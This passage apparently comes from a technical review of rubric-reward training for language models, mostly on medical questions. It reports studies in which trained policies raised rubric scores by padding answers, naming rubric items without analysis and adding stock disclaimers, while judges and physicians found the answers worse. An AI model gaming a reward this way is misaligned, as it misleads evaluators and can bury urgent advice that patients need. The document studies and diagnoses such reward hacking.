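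The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions of quality. The table shows how the ratings changed from the untrained model to the trained one, averaged over the three judges. The second column shows the results of repeating the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Dimension | Medical prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
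| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The reversal is much weaker on HealthBench. Among the 718 prompts without a tie, the judges preferred the trained policy on 68% with the physicians' rubrics, and the untrained model on 57% without them. Length may explain part of the difference, since the trained policy's answers were 2.8 times as long as the untrained model's on the first set of prompts and 1.7 times as long on HealthBench.

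The rubric-free judges still received instructions that listed the five dimensions in the table, two of which, conciseness and relevance, count against padding. They were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge asked only which answer was better might have favored the untrained model less often.

The factual ratings also depend on length, because the scale counts errors. An answer with one or two mistakes gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3, however many correct statements it contains. The team also counted the factual claims in each answer. As answers to a given prompt met more presence criteria during training, they contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01). The policy probably made more mistakes because it made more claims,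 not because its claims became less accurate. A patient who acts on one of those mistakes may still be worse off.

Each of the three judges rated the trained policy lower overall. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality fell in all four runs, though a stronger training judge reduced the decline. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

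### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is that the criteria mostly check for what an answer should include. They had a model classify 12,956 of RubricHub's criteria, and presence criteria made up 90.2% of the total weight, while absence criteria made up 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might become misleading or bloated.

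Training improved what the rubrics rewarded. The share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer without knowing anything about the case.

HealthBench is more balanced, but presence criteria still make up about three-quarters of its weight. This may be why its scores rose where the rubric-free judges found a decline. Physicians wrote it independently of RubricHub, but both rubrics mostly reward inclusion, so the score gap alone won't reveal a weakness they share.

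The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The team didn't train a policy on a rubric with more weight on absence criteria, which would have tested it directly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes a similar reversal to the aggregation rule instead. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, and only models compared the trained and untrained answers, so physicians' preference between them is unknown.

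### When people compare the answers

In a study of research planning, people preferred the trained policy's plans. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained the model Qwen3-30B to write research plans and used a frozen copy of it as the judge. Another model had extracted a ten-item rubric for each research goal from a published paper. A plan met an item only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, one of which required it to be efficient in cost and effort.

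Late in training, the gains recorded by the policy's own judge, a frozen copy of the model, did not hold up under a stronger judge on some guidelines. The frozen copy's scores rose throughout training, and Claude 4 Sonnet's scores for the same plans and rubrics rose with them until about step 120, then began to diverge. On cost and effort, the frozen copy rated the plans as more efficient over time, while Claude rated them as less efficient. Later plans also contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker judge's scores.

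Goel and colleagues used Claude's scores to choose the policy from step 100, before the divergence. They asked 25 machine learning experts to compare its plans with the untrained model's for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. The experts preferred the trained policy's plans in 70.0% of comparisons, but rated them better on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps, in only 36.4%. The experts shared Claude's doubts about efficiency, which supports the stronger judge where the training judge had been too generous.

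Rubric training doesn't always produce answers that lose on overall quality. Several differences could explain why the plans of Goel and colleagues won and the medical answers of Mahmoud and colleagues lost. Goel and colleagues took a full point off the reward for any plan over 750 words, so the policy couldn't gain by writing longer and longer plans. They also stopped training early and used human evaluators. The experts never saw plans from after step 120, so the study can't show whether they too would have stopped favoring the policy's plans once the two judges diverged.

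## Tracing a gap to the criteria a policy targets

Goel and colleagues could tell what was wrong with their later plans because the judges had scored cost and effort separately. Often a team knows only that the total score rose on one rubric and fell on another. Padding, missed decisions or a judge's dislike of long answers could each explain that. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) gives the fullest example of finding the cause. Its researchers read the answers, edited answers from before training to see which changes raised the reward, and then retrained the policy, changing one thing each time.

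### Two physician-written rubrics that disagree

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical prompts. Doubao-mini was the training judge, and the reward was a weighted sum of its verdicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The scores for the trained policy are averages over three runs.

| HealthBench criteria | Untrained | Trained | Change |
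|---|---|---|---|
| Case-specific | 26.6 | 32.1 | +5.5 |
| Consensus | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |

The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with its consensus score falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

The paper calls the case-specific score the proxy that training optimizes, but neither set of criteria supplied the reward. The reward came from RubricHub's criteria, which language models wrote for prompts from a separate medical collection (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *RubricHub*). The appendices of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* report no overlap between RubricHub and the HealthBench criteria, though they describe no search for near-duplicates. As far as the paper shows, the same training raised the answers' scores on one physician-written rubric and lowered them on another.

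HealthBench indirectly influenced the training rubrics. Li and colleagues compared ways of building rubrics partly by the HealthBench scores of the resulting policies. They left out negative criteria because a policy trained without them scored 66.2 and one trained with them scored 63.2. They attributed the lower score to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. HealthBench scores therefore helped them choose rubrics without penalties, and they would not have noticed harm that barely affected those scores.

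### What the answers looked like

Training lengthened the average answer from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One requires a clear referral, without wordiness or indirectness that distracts the parent from seeking care. The other requires the answer either to ask for the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency or to give advice for each likely situation.

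The team repeated the runs, saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and graded answers to 300 consensus prompts. The score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8, so stopping training halfway would have avoided little of the loss.

The result might also have reflected a quirk in how the judge scores long answers, so the team tried two other judges. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, the score rose 17.7 points on the case-specific criteria and fell 8.2 points on the consensus criteria. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, the consensus score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. The consensus score fell under all three judges, but the drop ranged from 8 to 28 points.

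The judges also disagreed more after training. The share of positive consensus criteria that Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% on the untrained model's answers to about 45% on the trained policy's. Either Doubao-lite was too lenient with the long answers or DeepSeek-V4-Pro was too strict. On HealthBench's own set of physician-graded answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other (macro-F1 of 0.62 and 0.65). It did worst on the theme the paper calls complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57 among physicians. We can therefore be much more confident that there was a loss than about how large it was.

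### Editing answers to find what raises the reward

Reading a policy's outputs shows what it does but not which criteria led it to do so. The team took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited each in several ways, and recorded how the training reward changed, in points out of 100. These edits test a single reward, whereas Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to see whether gains on one rubric carried over to another.

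| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the rubric without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

The paraphrase shows roughly how much the reward moves when nothing of substance changes. Compared with that movement, adding a dangerous test or deleting the key recommendation barely lowers the reward. If the effects are additive, deleting the key recommendation and adding one named item would raise an answer's reward by 6.4 points.

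One of RubricHub's rubrics shows why. The user has been in a car accident, has neck and abdominal pain, and asks what the cause could be. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing the urgent warning signs earns 10 points, or 4% of the reward, while repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident earns 8.

The reward also barely depended on where added material went. In 35 medical answers where the team could compare similar amounts of extra material, the reward rose by 41.4 points when they put it at the end and by 40.3 when they worked it into the text. Training on this reward therefore gives a policy little incentive to keep the urgent advice prominent.

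A team can run such edits before training by grading a few thousand answers. But it has to guess which edits to try, and the ones here imitated habits already seen in trained policies. The exploits that emerge in training also depend on what the starting model tends to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that check mathematics answers. In all 12 of their main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the trick with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting model used it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. An audit of a rubric reward should likewise count how often the starting model already names items without analyzing them.

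### Why a sum favors cheap criteria

Suppose all weights are positive, as in RubricHub's medical rubrics, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$. The expected reward under a weighted sum is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by a given amount always adds the same amount to the expected reward, regardless of the rest of the answer. Suppose two criteria are each worth 8 of 100 points, and the policy meets each 30% of the time. One requires the right decision about urgency, and the other requires a reminder to drink fluids, which takes only a stock sentence. If training raises the first probability to 35% and the second to 90%, the improvement on urgency adds 0.4 points to the expected reward and the improvement on the reminder adds 4.8.

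The paper presents this as an argument about the objective and doesn't claim to prove what training will produce. Graded scores can add another imbalance. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that even a judge that correctly separates met from unmet criteria may leave a wider score gap for one criterion than for another, so two equally weighted criteria contribute unequal gains.

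### Changing one thing and retraining

The edits suggest a cause, but only retraining can test it. The team first tested several explanations unrelated to how the verdicts were combined. Every policy in the table below was trained on the weighted sum.

| Change to training | Consensus score | Case-specific score | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum, unchanged | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
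| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| New weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% and left the consensus score almost unchanged. This doesn't completely rule out length as a cause of the gap, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The policies trained with grouped criteria, described below, provide stronger evidence against length, because their answers were longer than the shortened ones but scored 8 to 10 points higher.

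The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria from the score, and turned criteria that rewarded needless tests into small penalties. The consensus score didn't recover, so poor weighting of the existing criteria is unlikely to be the main cause.

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model during training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The weak penalty removed most of the gain on the case-specific criteria and hardly helped on the consensus criteria. The strong penalty restored most of the consensus score, but mainly by keeping the policy close to the starting model.

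The team also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Li and colleagues had released answers for this purpose. GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each prompt, and the one that scored best on the rubric was kept. A policy trained on these answers scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, above the untrained model, and its HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 35.1. The paper concludes that the data does harm only when it is used as an additive reward. That is plausible, but the policy was also copying a much stronger model, and picking the best of six answers is far milder optimization than 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The control therefore shows that material selected with these rubrics can teach a model to give good answers, but it can't show that adding up the criteria caused the harm.

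### Criteria that must hold together

The next test changed how the verdicts were combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides a rubric into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a negative criterion means avoiding the fault, and 0 if not. Write $G_k$ for the criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ for the sum of their weights, ignoring minus signs. The reward is then

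$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Failing any criterion in a group makes the product zero. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at a rate equal to the group's weight times the probability that the answer meets all the other criteria in the group. Meeting one criterion therefore earns almost nothing if the answer is unlikely to meet the others, and earns the group's full weight if the answer already meets them.

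The four answers about the feverish baby in the first section show both the benefit and a remaining problem. We can group the advice to see a doctor with avoiding aspirin, worth 12 points together, and the thermometer with the feeds, worth 8 together.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A: doctor and feeds, but recommends aspirin | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: thermometer and feeds, no doctor | 0.5 | 0.4 |
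| C: doctor and feeds, no aspirin | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| D: feeds only | 0.25 | 0 |

Answer A no longer gets credit for advice that comes with a dangerous drug. But the average reward is now 0.25, below answer B's, so the update makes B more likely even though B never mentions a doctor. The reward still adds the group scores together, so a complete section on home care can make up for a missing referral. Putting all four criteria in one group would prevent this, but then every answer would score 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

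In the version that kept RubricHub's wording, grouping raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss, and raised the case-specific score from 32.1 to 33.8. The gain over the weighted sum ranged from 3.5 to 14.5 points across the three pairs of runs, so its size is uncertain. The judge was also instructed that all the criteria in a group had to hold, and it returned one verdict per group. Reading criteria together may have made the judge stricter or more attentive, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the formula.

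The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites the criteria. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro turns each rubric into two to five descriptions, such as one for recognizing an emergency and one for explaining the likely causes. Each description ends in a failure clause, which states when the answer gets no credit for that part, such as when it presents an urgent situation as routine. ProRubric reached 36.8 on the consensus criteria and 35.0 on the case-specific ones, and removing the failure clauses lowered the consensus score to 34.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also the reference judge, so it might have given higher scores to policies trained on its own wording. When Doubao-lite wrote the descriptions instead, one run scored 38.1, compared with 39.8 for the original run with the same seed.

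All of these scores are well below the untrained model's 54.1. In the car-accident rubric, ProRubric raises the points lost for not sending the user for urgent care to 59 of 233, but an answer with this failure can still earn the other 75% of the reward. ProRubric's answers also averaged 9,800 characters, since adding another full section still earns credit.

When the edits were repeated with the original wording in groups, naming an item changed the reward by −0.3 points instead of +7.3. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, and by 2.2 under ProRubric. The untrained answers probably failed most groups already, and removing advice from a failed group doesn't lower the reward. Grouping seems to have helped mainly by ending the credit for isolated mentions, because it hardly raised the penalty for leaving out the most important advice.

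Other methods apply stricter conditions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) withholds credit for a criterion if the answer hasn't met another criterion it depends on, so someone must annotate these dependencies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not train policies with either method.

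### Science, dialogue and writing

The collapse was largest in medicine. To compare subjects, the team trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade answers to 200 prompts per subject on four common criteria. An answer should address the main request first, fit the user's situation, include only helpful material, and distinguish supported claims from uncertain ones. These scores are not comparable with the consensus scores above. Judges also compared answers from trained and untrained models without a rubric. The last two columns show the share of decided comparisons in which they preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the weighted sum.

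| Subject | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Part of the difference comes from what the rubrics require. An answer can meet many medical criteria by mentioning an item, but a science criterion may require it to derive a threshold energy, and naming that quantity isn't enough. Naming an item left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. But the reward rose by 10.8 points when an answer added correct, unrequested material, so a policy could gain reward by writing more even without mentioning items it doesn't explain.

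The edits don't predict the ranking of the subjects. Naming an item raised the reward by 2.4 points in dialogue and lowered it by 0.8 in science, yet the science policy lost more. In writing, adding unrequested material raised the reward by 18.9 points and hurt the score for including only helpful material more than in any other subject, but the trained policy improved. The paper doesn't explain this. The science rubrics also had 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 for the other subjects, and they included penalties. With only four subjects, the effect of the task can't be separated from the effect of the rubric's form.

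The effect of grouping also varied by domain. Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised the dialogue score by 7.6 points, back to the untrained level, but raised the science score by only 2.6. ProRubric, which rewrote the criteria, raised the science score by 7.5. On ResearchQA, where the rubrics reward wide coverage of a field, ProRubric scored 61.1, slightly below the weighted sum's 62.9.

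The two judges disagree in science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151, preferred the trained one in 15, and was undecided in the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference also conflicts with its own ratings on the four criteria, where it scored the trained policy's answers 12 to 13 points lower than the untrained model's on the same prompts, mostly because of unnecessary material. In the whole-answer comparisons, it apparently gave more weight to their greater completeness than to their length. A researcher who wants a broad survey might reasonably agree with it. Mahmoud and colleagues had found a milder preference for the untrained model in science, where their strong-judge policy won 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

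In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the weighted sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in two-thirds of decided comparisons, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in only a fifth. It is therefore unclear whether ProRubric's medical training improved the model.

### A bad sum or missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar reversal to rubrics leaving important failures unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the reversal to summing the criterion scores. The two studies used different policies and judges but the same collection of medical rubrics, so they offer competing explanations of much the same result.

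The best evidence for the second account is that grouping recovered about 9 points without changing any criterion's wording. Mahmoud and colleagues had proposed three direct tests of their explanation: reweighting categories of criteria, adding targeted negative criteria, and updating the rubrics during training. The new weights described above, which come close to the reweighting test, made no difference.

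An appendix experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes close to adding a negative criterion, and it supports Mahmoud and colleagues' account. The team added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table gives the consensus scores with and without this criterion.

| How the reward combines criteria | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
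|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

With the sum unchanged, the new criterion recovered 8.2 points, almost as many as grouping did. Because the criterion resembles what the physicians' consensus criteria check, the paper doesn't count it as part of its method. Both this resemblance and the criterion's weight, between a sixth and a third of the total, probably enlarge the gain. But the result contradicts the paper's claim that only changes to aggregation raised the score while the policy was still learning.

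The policies trained on one overall score fit either account. For these, the judge read the original list of criteria and rated the whole answer from 1 to 10. This removes the separate reward for each criterion but also lets the judge mark down padding that no criterion mentions. ProRubric's failure clauses likewise add requirements. Only the grouping that kept the original wording tests aggregation without adding requirements.

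The two explanations are compatible, and the table suggests that both are partly right. ProRubric alone gained 10.8 points over the weighted sum, the added criterion alone gained 8.2, and together they gained 17.1, close to the 19 expected if they corrected separate problems. A weighted sum rewards superficial mentions when they satisfy many of the rubric's criteria, and padding doesn't lower the score unless a criterion penalizes it. A team with a similar gap could first try adding a penalty for padding, which is easier because it doesn't require regrouping the rubric. The team would then need a held-out rubric that doesn't repeat the penalty, or it would be testing the policy on a criterion used in training.

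## What a score gap, or its absence, cannot show

Even when two rubrics have nothing in common, a team may see a score gap and blame criterion targeting when the policy has really improved, or see no gap and trust a policy whose answers have got worse. Each mistake has several possible causes, which call for different checks.

### Gaps that honest training can produce

A low held-out score may only mean that the rubric is hard. Google's AI-written search summaries earned 38.2% of the points when Agnoli and colleagues graded them with HealthBench's criteria, and nothing suggests that Google had trained them to satisfy another medical rubric. The summaries averaged 283 words and earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but 21.6% of those for completeness, so much of the shortfall came from what they left out. Grading the untrained model on the same rubric shows how much of a gap existed before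 training, and a crossed design shows whether one rubric is easier to improve on.

Genuine improvement on the training rubric may also fail to raise the held-out score. When Skalnes and colleagues edited answers, the edited versions met at most 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had missed. A team therefore needs to run an edit test on its own rubrics before it can interpret a gap.

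Random judging errors can widen a gap too, if the judge makes more of them on the held-out rubric. Suppose the judge reverses a share $e$ of its verdicts at random. If an answer really meets a share $p$ of the criteria, the judge will on average report

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If the judge gets a fraction $e$ of verdicts wrong, equally often for met and unmet criteria, the measured gain is the real gain times $1-2e$. Suppose a policy's real gain is 20 points on both rubrics. The training criteria check for simple mentions, and the judge gets 5% of them wrong. The held-out criteria ask whether the advice suits the patient, and the judge gets 20% of those wrong. The measured gains are 18 and 12 points, so the gap grows by 6 points even without any targeting of the training rubric. To test for this, physicians can use both rubrics to grade a sample of answers from before and after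 training. If the gap is just as large with their verdicts, the judge's errors don't explain it.

The untrained model may also score well on the held-out rubric because it writes little. Suppose it tells the parent of the feverish baby in two sentences that it can't examine the baby and that a doctor should do so today. This reply gets full marks on a rubric made up of absence criteria, such as no dangerous drugs, no false reassurance and no irrelevant material. After training, the model also explains how to take the baby's temperature and when to call an ambulance, but it adds an irrelevant paragraph about teething. Its held-out score falls, although many parents would find the new answer more useful.

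The untrained model in Mahmoud and colleagues' paper showed this pattern, meeting a much larger share of the absence criteria than of the presence criteria. A team can check for the problem by grading the same two cautious sentences as the reply to every prompt. If this stock reply scores about as well as the untrained model, the rubric is rewarding brevity, and a drop from the untrained model's score is weak evidence of harm.

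### When physicians want different answers

A gap can also reflect a real difference in what experts value. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about hospital patients. They cut each patient's record at a random point. A model that could read the whole record wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric based on what the care team did next. Qwen3-8B saw only the record up to the cut. After reinforcement learning, the researchers merged the trained model's weights with those of the starting model.

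On new patients, with rubrics from the same source, the merged model scored 84.9%, compared with 75.3% for the starting model. On HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by other people, it scored 41.5%, compared with 36.4%. The gain on HealthBench was about half as large. A suspicious reader might attribute the difference to training that targeted the first source's rubrics, but the prompts differed too.

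Four physicians then compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged the spine cases, and two family physicians judged the obesity cases. The table shows how often each pair preferred the merged model.

| Merged model compared with | Orthopaedic surgeons | Family physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model | 94.2% | 82.2% |
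| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |

Both pairs preferred the merged model to the starting model, so the smaller gain on HealthBench didn't mean that its answers had got worse. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric reward, because reinforcement learning alone had raised the score on the team's own rubrics only to 78.0%, and the rest of the gain came from merging.

The pair of surgeons and the pair of family physicians disagreed about GPT-5. The merged model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters and GPT-5's about 3,000. The surgeons wanted exhaustive answers, and in one comment described missing something as "medical negligence". The family physicians wanted the main answer first and fewer tests, because tests use up limited resources. A held-out rubric written by the family physicians would probably have shown a wider gap than one written by the surgeons, even for identical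 answers. But the pairs judged different cases, which may explain some of their disagreement.

A team that finds a gap can ask both groups of rubric writers to compare answers from the trained and untrained models blind, using the same prompts. If each group prefers the answers its own rubric favors, the gap reflects a difference in values. If both groups prefer the untrained model's answers, training has probably made the answers worse.

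### When physicians disagree about a verdict

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on HealthBench's consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The rate was 30.0% for cases about asking the user for missing context and 25.8% for those about emergency referrals.

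Individual physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing one grader with another would hardly change an average over many prompts. Most of the variation, 81.8%, was specific to the case. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency in that share.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked important details, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the uncertainty lay only in the medical evidence, the rate was 13.4%. If most of a score gap comes from prompts that leave out important details, such as "My baby has a fever", a team should be slower to attribute it to the policy. Adding the missing details to those prompts, such as the baby's age and other symptoms, and grading new answers would show whether the gap depended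 on them.

Graders still disagree when they have a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers to medical flashcards with the correct answer in view. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

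Random disagreement mostly averages out over thousands of verdicts. Disagreement is a bigger problem when training produces many answers that physicians read differently. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade the same answers, giving 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Where agreement was weakest, the answers were often plausible but left things such as emergency thresholds or follow-up plans implicit. Mahmoud and colleagues found three common judge errors, one of which was giving credit for implied content. In some of those cases, a lenient physician might also have given credit.

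A team can test whether disagreement explains a gap by having at least three physicians judge each of the criteria that contribute most to it, then recalculating the gap using only unanimous verdicts. If the gap remains, it isn't due to disagreement over those verdicts. The test is less informative when the gap disappears, because physicians tend to agree on the clearest cases.

### Faults that neither rubric catches

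When the two scores rise together, both rubrics may be missing the same faults. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this with medical answers written by OpenAI's o3. A second model inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. One edited answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose and got almost the same score as the original.

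The rubrics of three physician-written or model-written benchmarks, including HealthBench, often gave the same score to an original answer and a version edited to contain an error. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers of a pair agreed 69.2% of the time. The rubrics worked best when a criterion checked the fact that was wrong, and worst when the error was an unexpected addition.

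In a separate experiment, the team compared 490 correct answers with false versions of them. For the hardest errors, RubricHub-style rubrics had a paired score of 0.792. This score is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets more points, counting ties as half. Without the criteria that checked specific facts, the score fell to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The team had given the rubric generator the relevant medical facts, so rubrics generated without them may do worse.

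A team can plant errors in its own policy's answers and see whether the score from either rubric falls. If both scores stay the same, agreement between the rubrics is no evidence that the answers are free of such errors. Farrow and colleagues caught some of the missed errors by adding criteria aimed at known error types and by checking claims against retrieved sources. Both methods also flagged some of o3's original answers, so someone has to check whether those flags are false alarms or real mistakes.

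Two rubrics can also share an error because their authors used the same sources. Suppose both groups relied on a guideline that has since lowered the maximum dose of a drug. A policy that learns to state the old dose gains points on both rubrics. A third group that consults the same guideline won't help, but a pharmacist who checks a sample of answers against current evidence would find the error.

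The training and held-out rubrics may reward the same form of answer, which is probably why the HealthBench score of Mahmoud and colleagues' policy rose while judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Even within one benchmark, the choice of held-out criteria matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a loss on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which a team that held out only the case-specific criteria would have missed. A blind comparison of whole answers can reveal such a problem without relying on a rubric.

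Finally, one judge may overrate the same answers on both rubrics. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models graded their own short answers more generously than models from other families did. In Nagar and colleagues' study, GPT-5 always preferred its own answers to the merged model's, while the surgeons usually preferred the merged model's. A policy that has learned to write like its judge may benefit from a similar bias under any rubric. The team should regrade the answers with a judge from another model family. Physicians should also grade a sample, because models from different families can still share a weakness.

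### What the number of points doesn't measure

A gap of 20 points doesn't mean twice as much gaming as a gap of 10, because the number depends partly on how the rubric's writers divided their criteria. Suppose a held-out criterion gives 6 points for naming at least one of three warning signs. The untrained model names one and the trained policy names all three, so both get 6 points. With three separate criteria worth 2 points each, the held-out score would have risen from 2 to 6, and the same answers would have produced a smaller gap.

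Dixit and Hosseini measured this effect in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), using HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with physician-written criteria. They split each criterion of the form "at least one of the following" into equal parts and had the same judge regrade the same answers. On the affected conversations, scores fell by 8.4 points with one judge and 15.9 with another. Splitting criteria of the form "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points, because answers could then earn partial credit.

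Neither version is necessarily right, since a physician may have meant that one warning sign is enough. The splits did not change the ranking of the study's six models, which fits Yang and colleagues' decision not to interpret the size of a gap.

A score gap also doesn't show what caused it. Rescoring the answers with another aggregation rule or a second judge shows how much the choice of rule or judge contributes to the measured gap, but not what in training produced the policy's behavior. If a policy learned to pad its answers because the training reward summed the criteria, it will keep padding them whichever rule the evaluator uses. To find that cause, the team has to retrain with a changed reward.

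A gap also isn't evidence that the model intends to game the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues define reward hacking by its result, a rising reward together with a move away from the intended quality, and not by intent. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded wording more likely whether or not the policy represents the rubric or the judge. Nagar and colleagues never showed their policy the rubric, which affected it only through the score. A team could test for something closer to intent by giving the policy the same questions with and without a notice that a rubric will determine its score. A change in the answers would show that the policy responds to information about grading, but it wouldn't establish a goal of deceiving anyone.

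Rubric scores also don't measure what happens to patients. In Nagar and colleagues' "outcome-grounded" rubrics, the outcome is mainly what the care team did next. They excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, assuming that the remaining records show successful care. The rubric could still penalize a different treatment that would have worked as well or better. A partner hospital has used the system for more than six months to draft thousands of notes a day, which shows that staff find a use for it but not that patients do better. Philipp and colleagues say their results "do not establish clinical safety". Establishing safety would take a study in which clinicians or patients used the trained and untrained models and researchers recorded events such as missed emergencies and harmful prescriptions.

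### Picking the best of twenty checkpoints

A held-out rubric becomes less reliable the more often a team uses it to make decisions. Suppose a team saves 20 equally good checkpoints and grades each on 300 prompts. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, each checkpoint's average has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The averages will therefore differ by chance, and the team will pick the checkpoint whose score chance raised the most.

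Let $e_n$ be the average size of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws it is about 1.87. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and every two checkpoints' errors have correlation $\rho$, the winner's score is too high by an average of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_n$$

If the errors are independent, the average overestimate is 1.7 × 1.87, or about 3.2 points. In practice the errors are correlated, because the checkpoints answer the same prompts and neighboring checkpoints write similar answers. An easy set of prompts raises all the scores together, which doesn't favor any one checkpoint. The table gives the average overestimate in points.

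| Checkpoints compared | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
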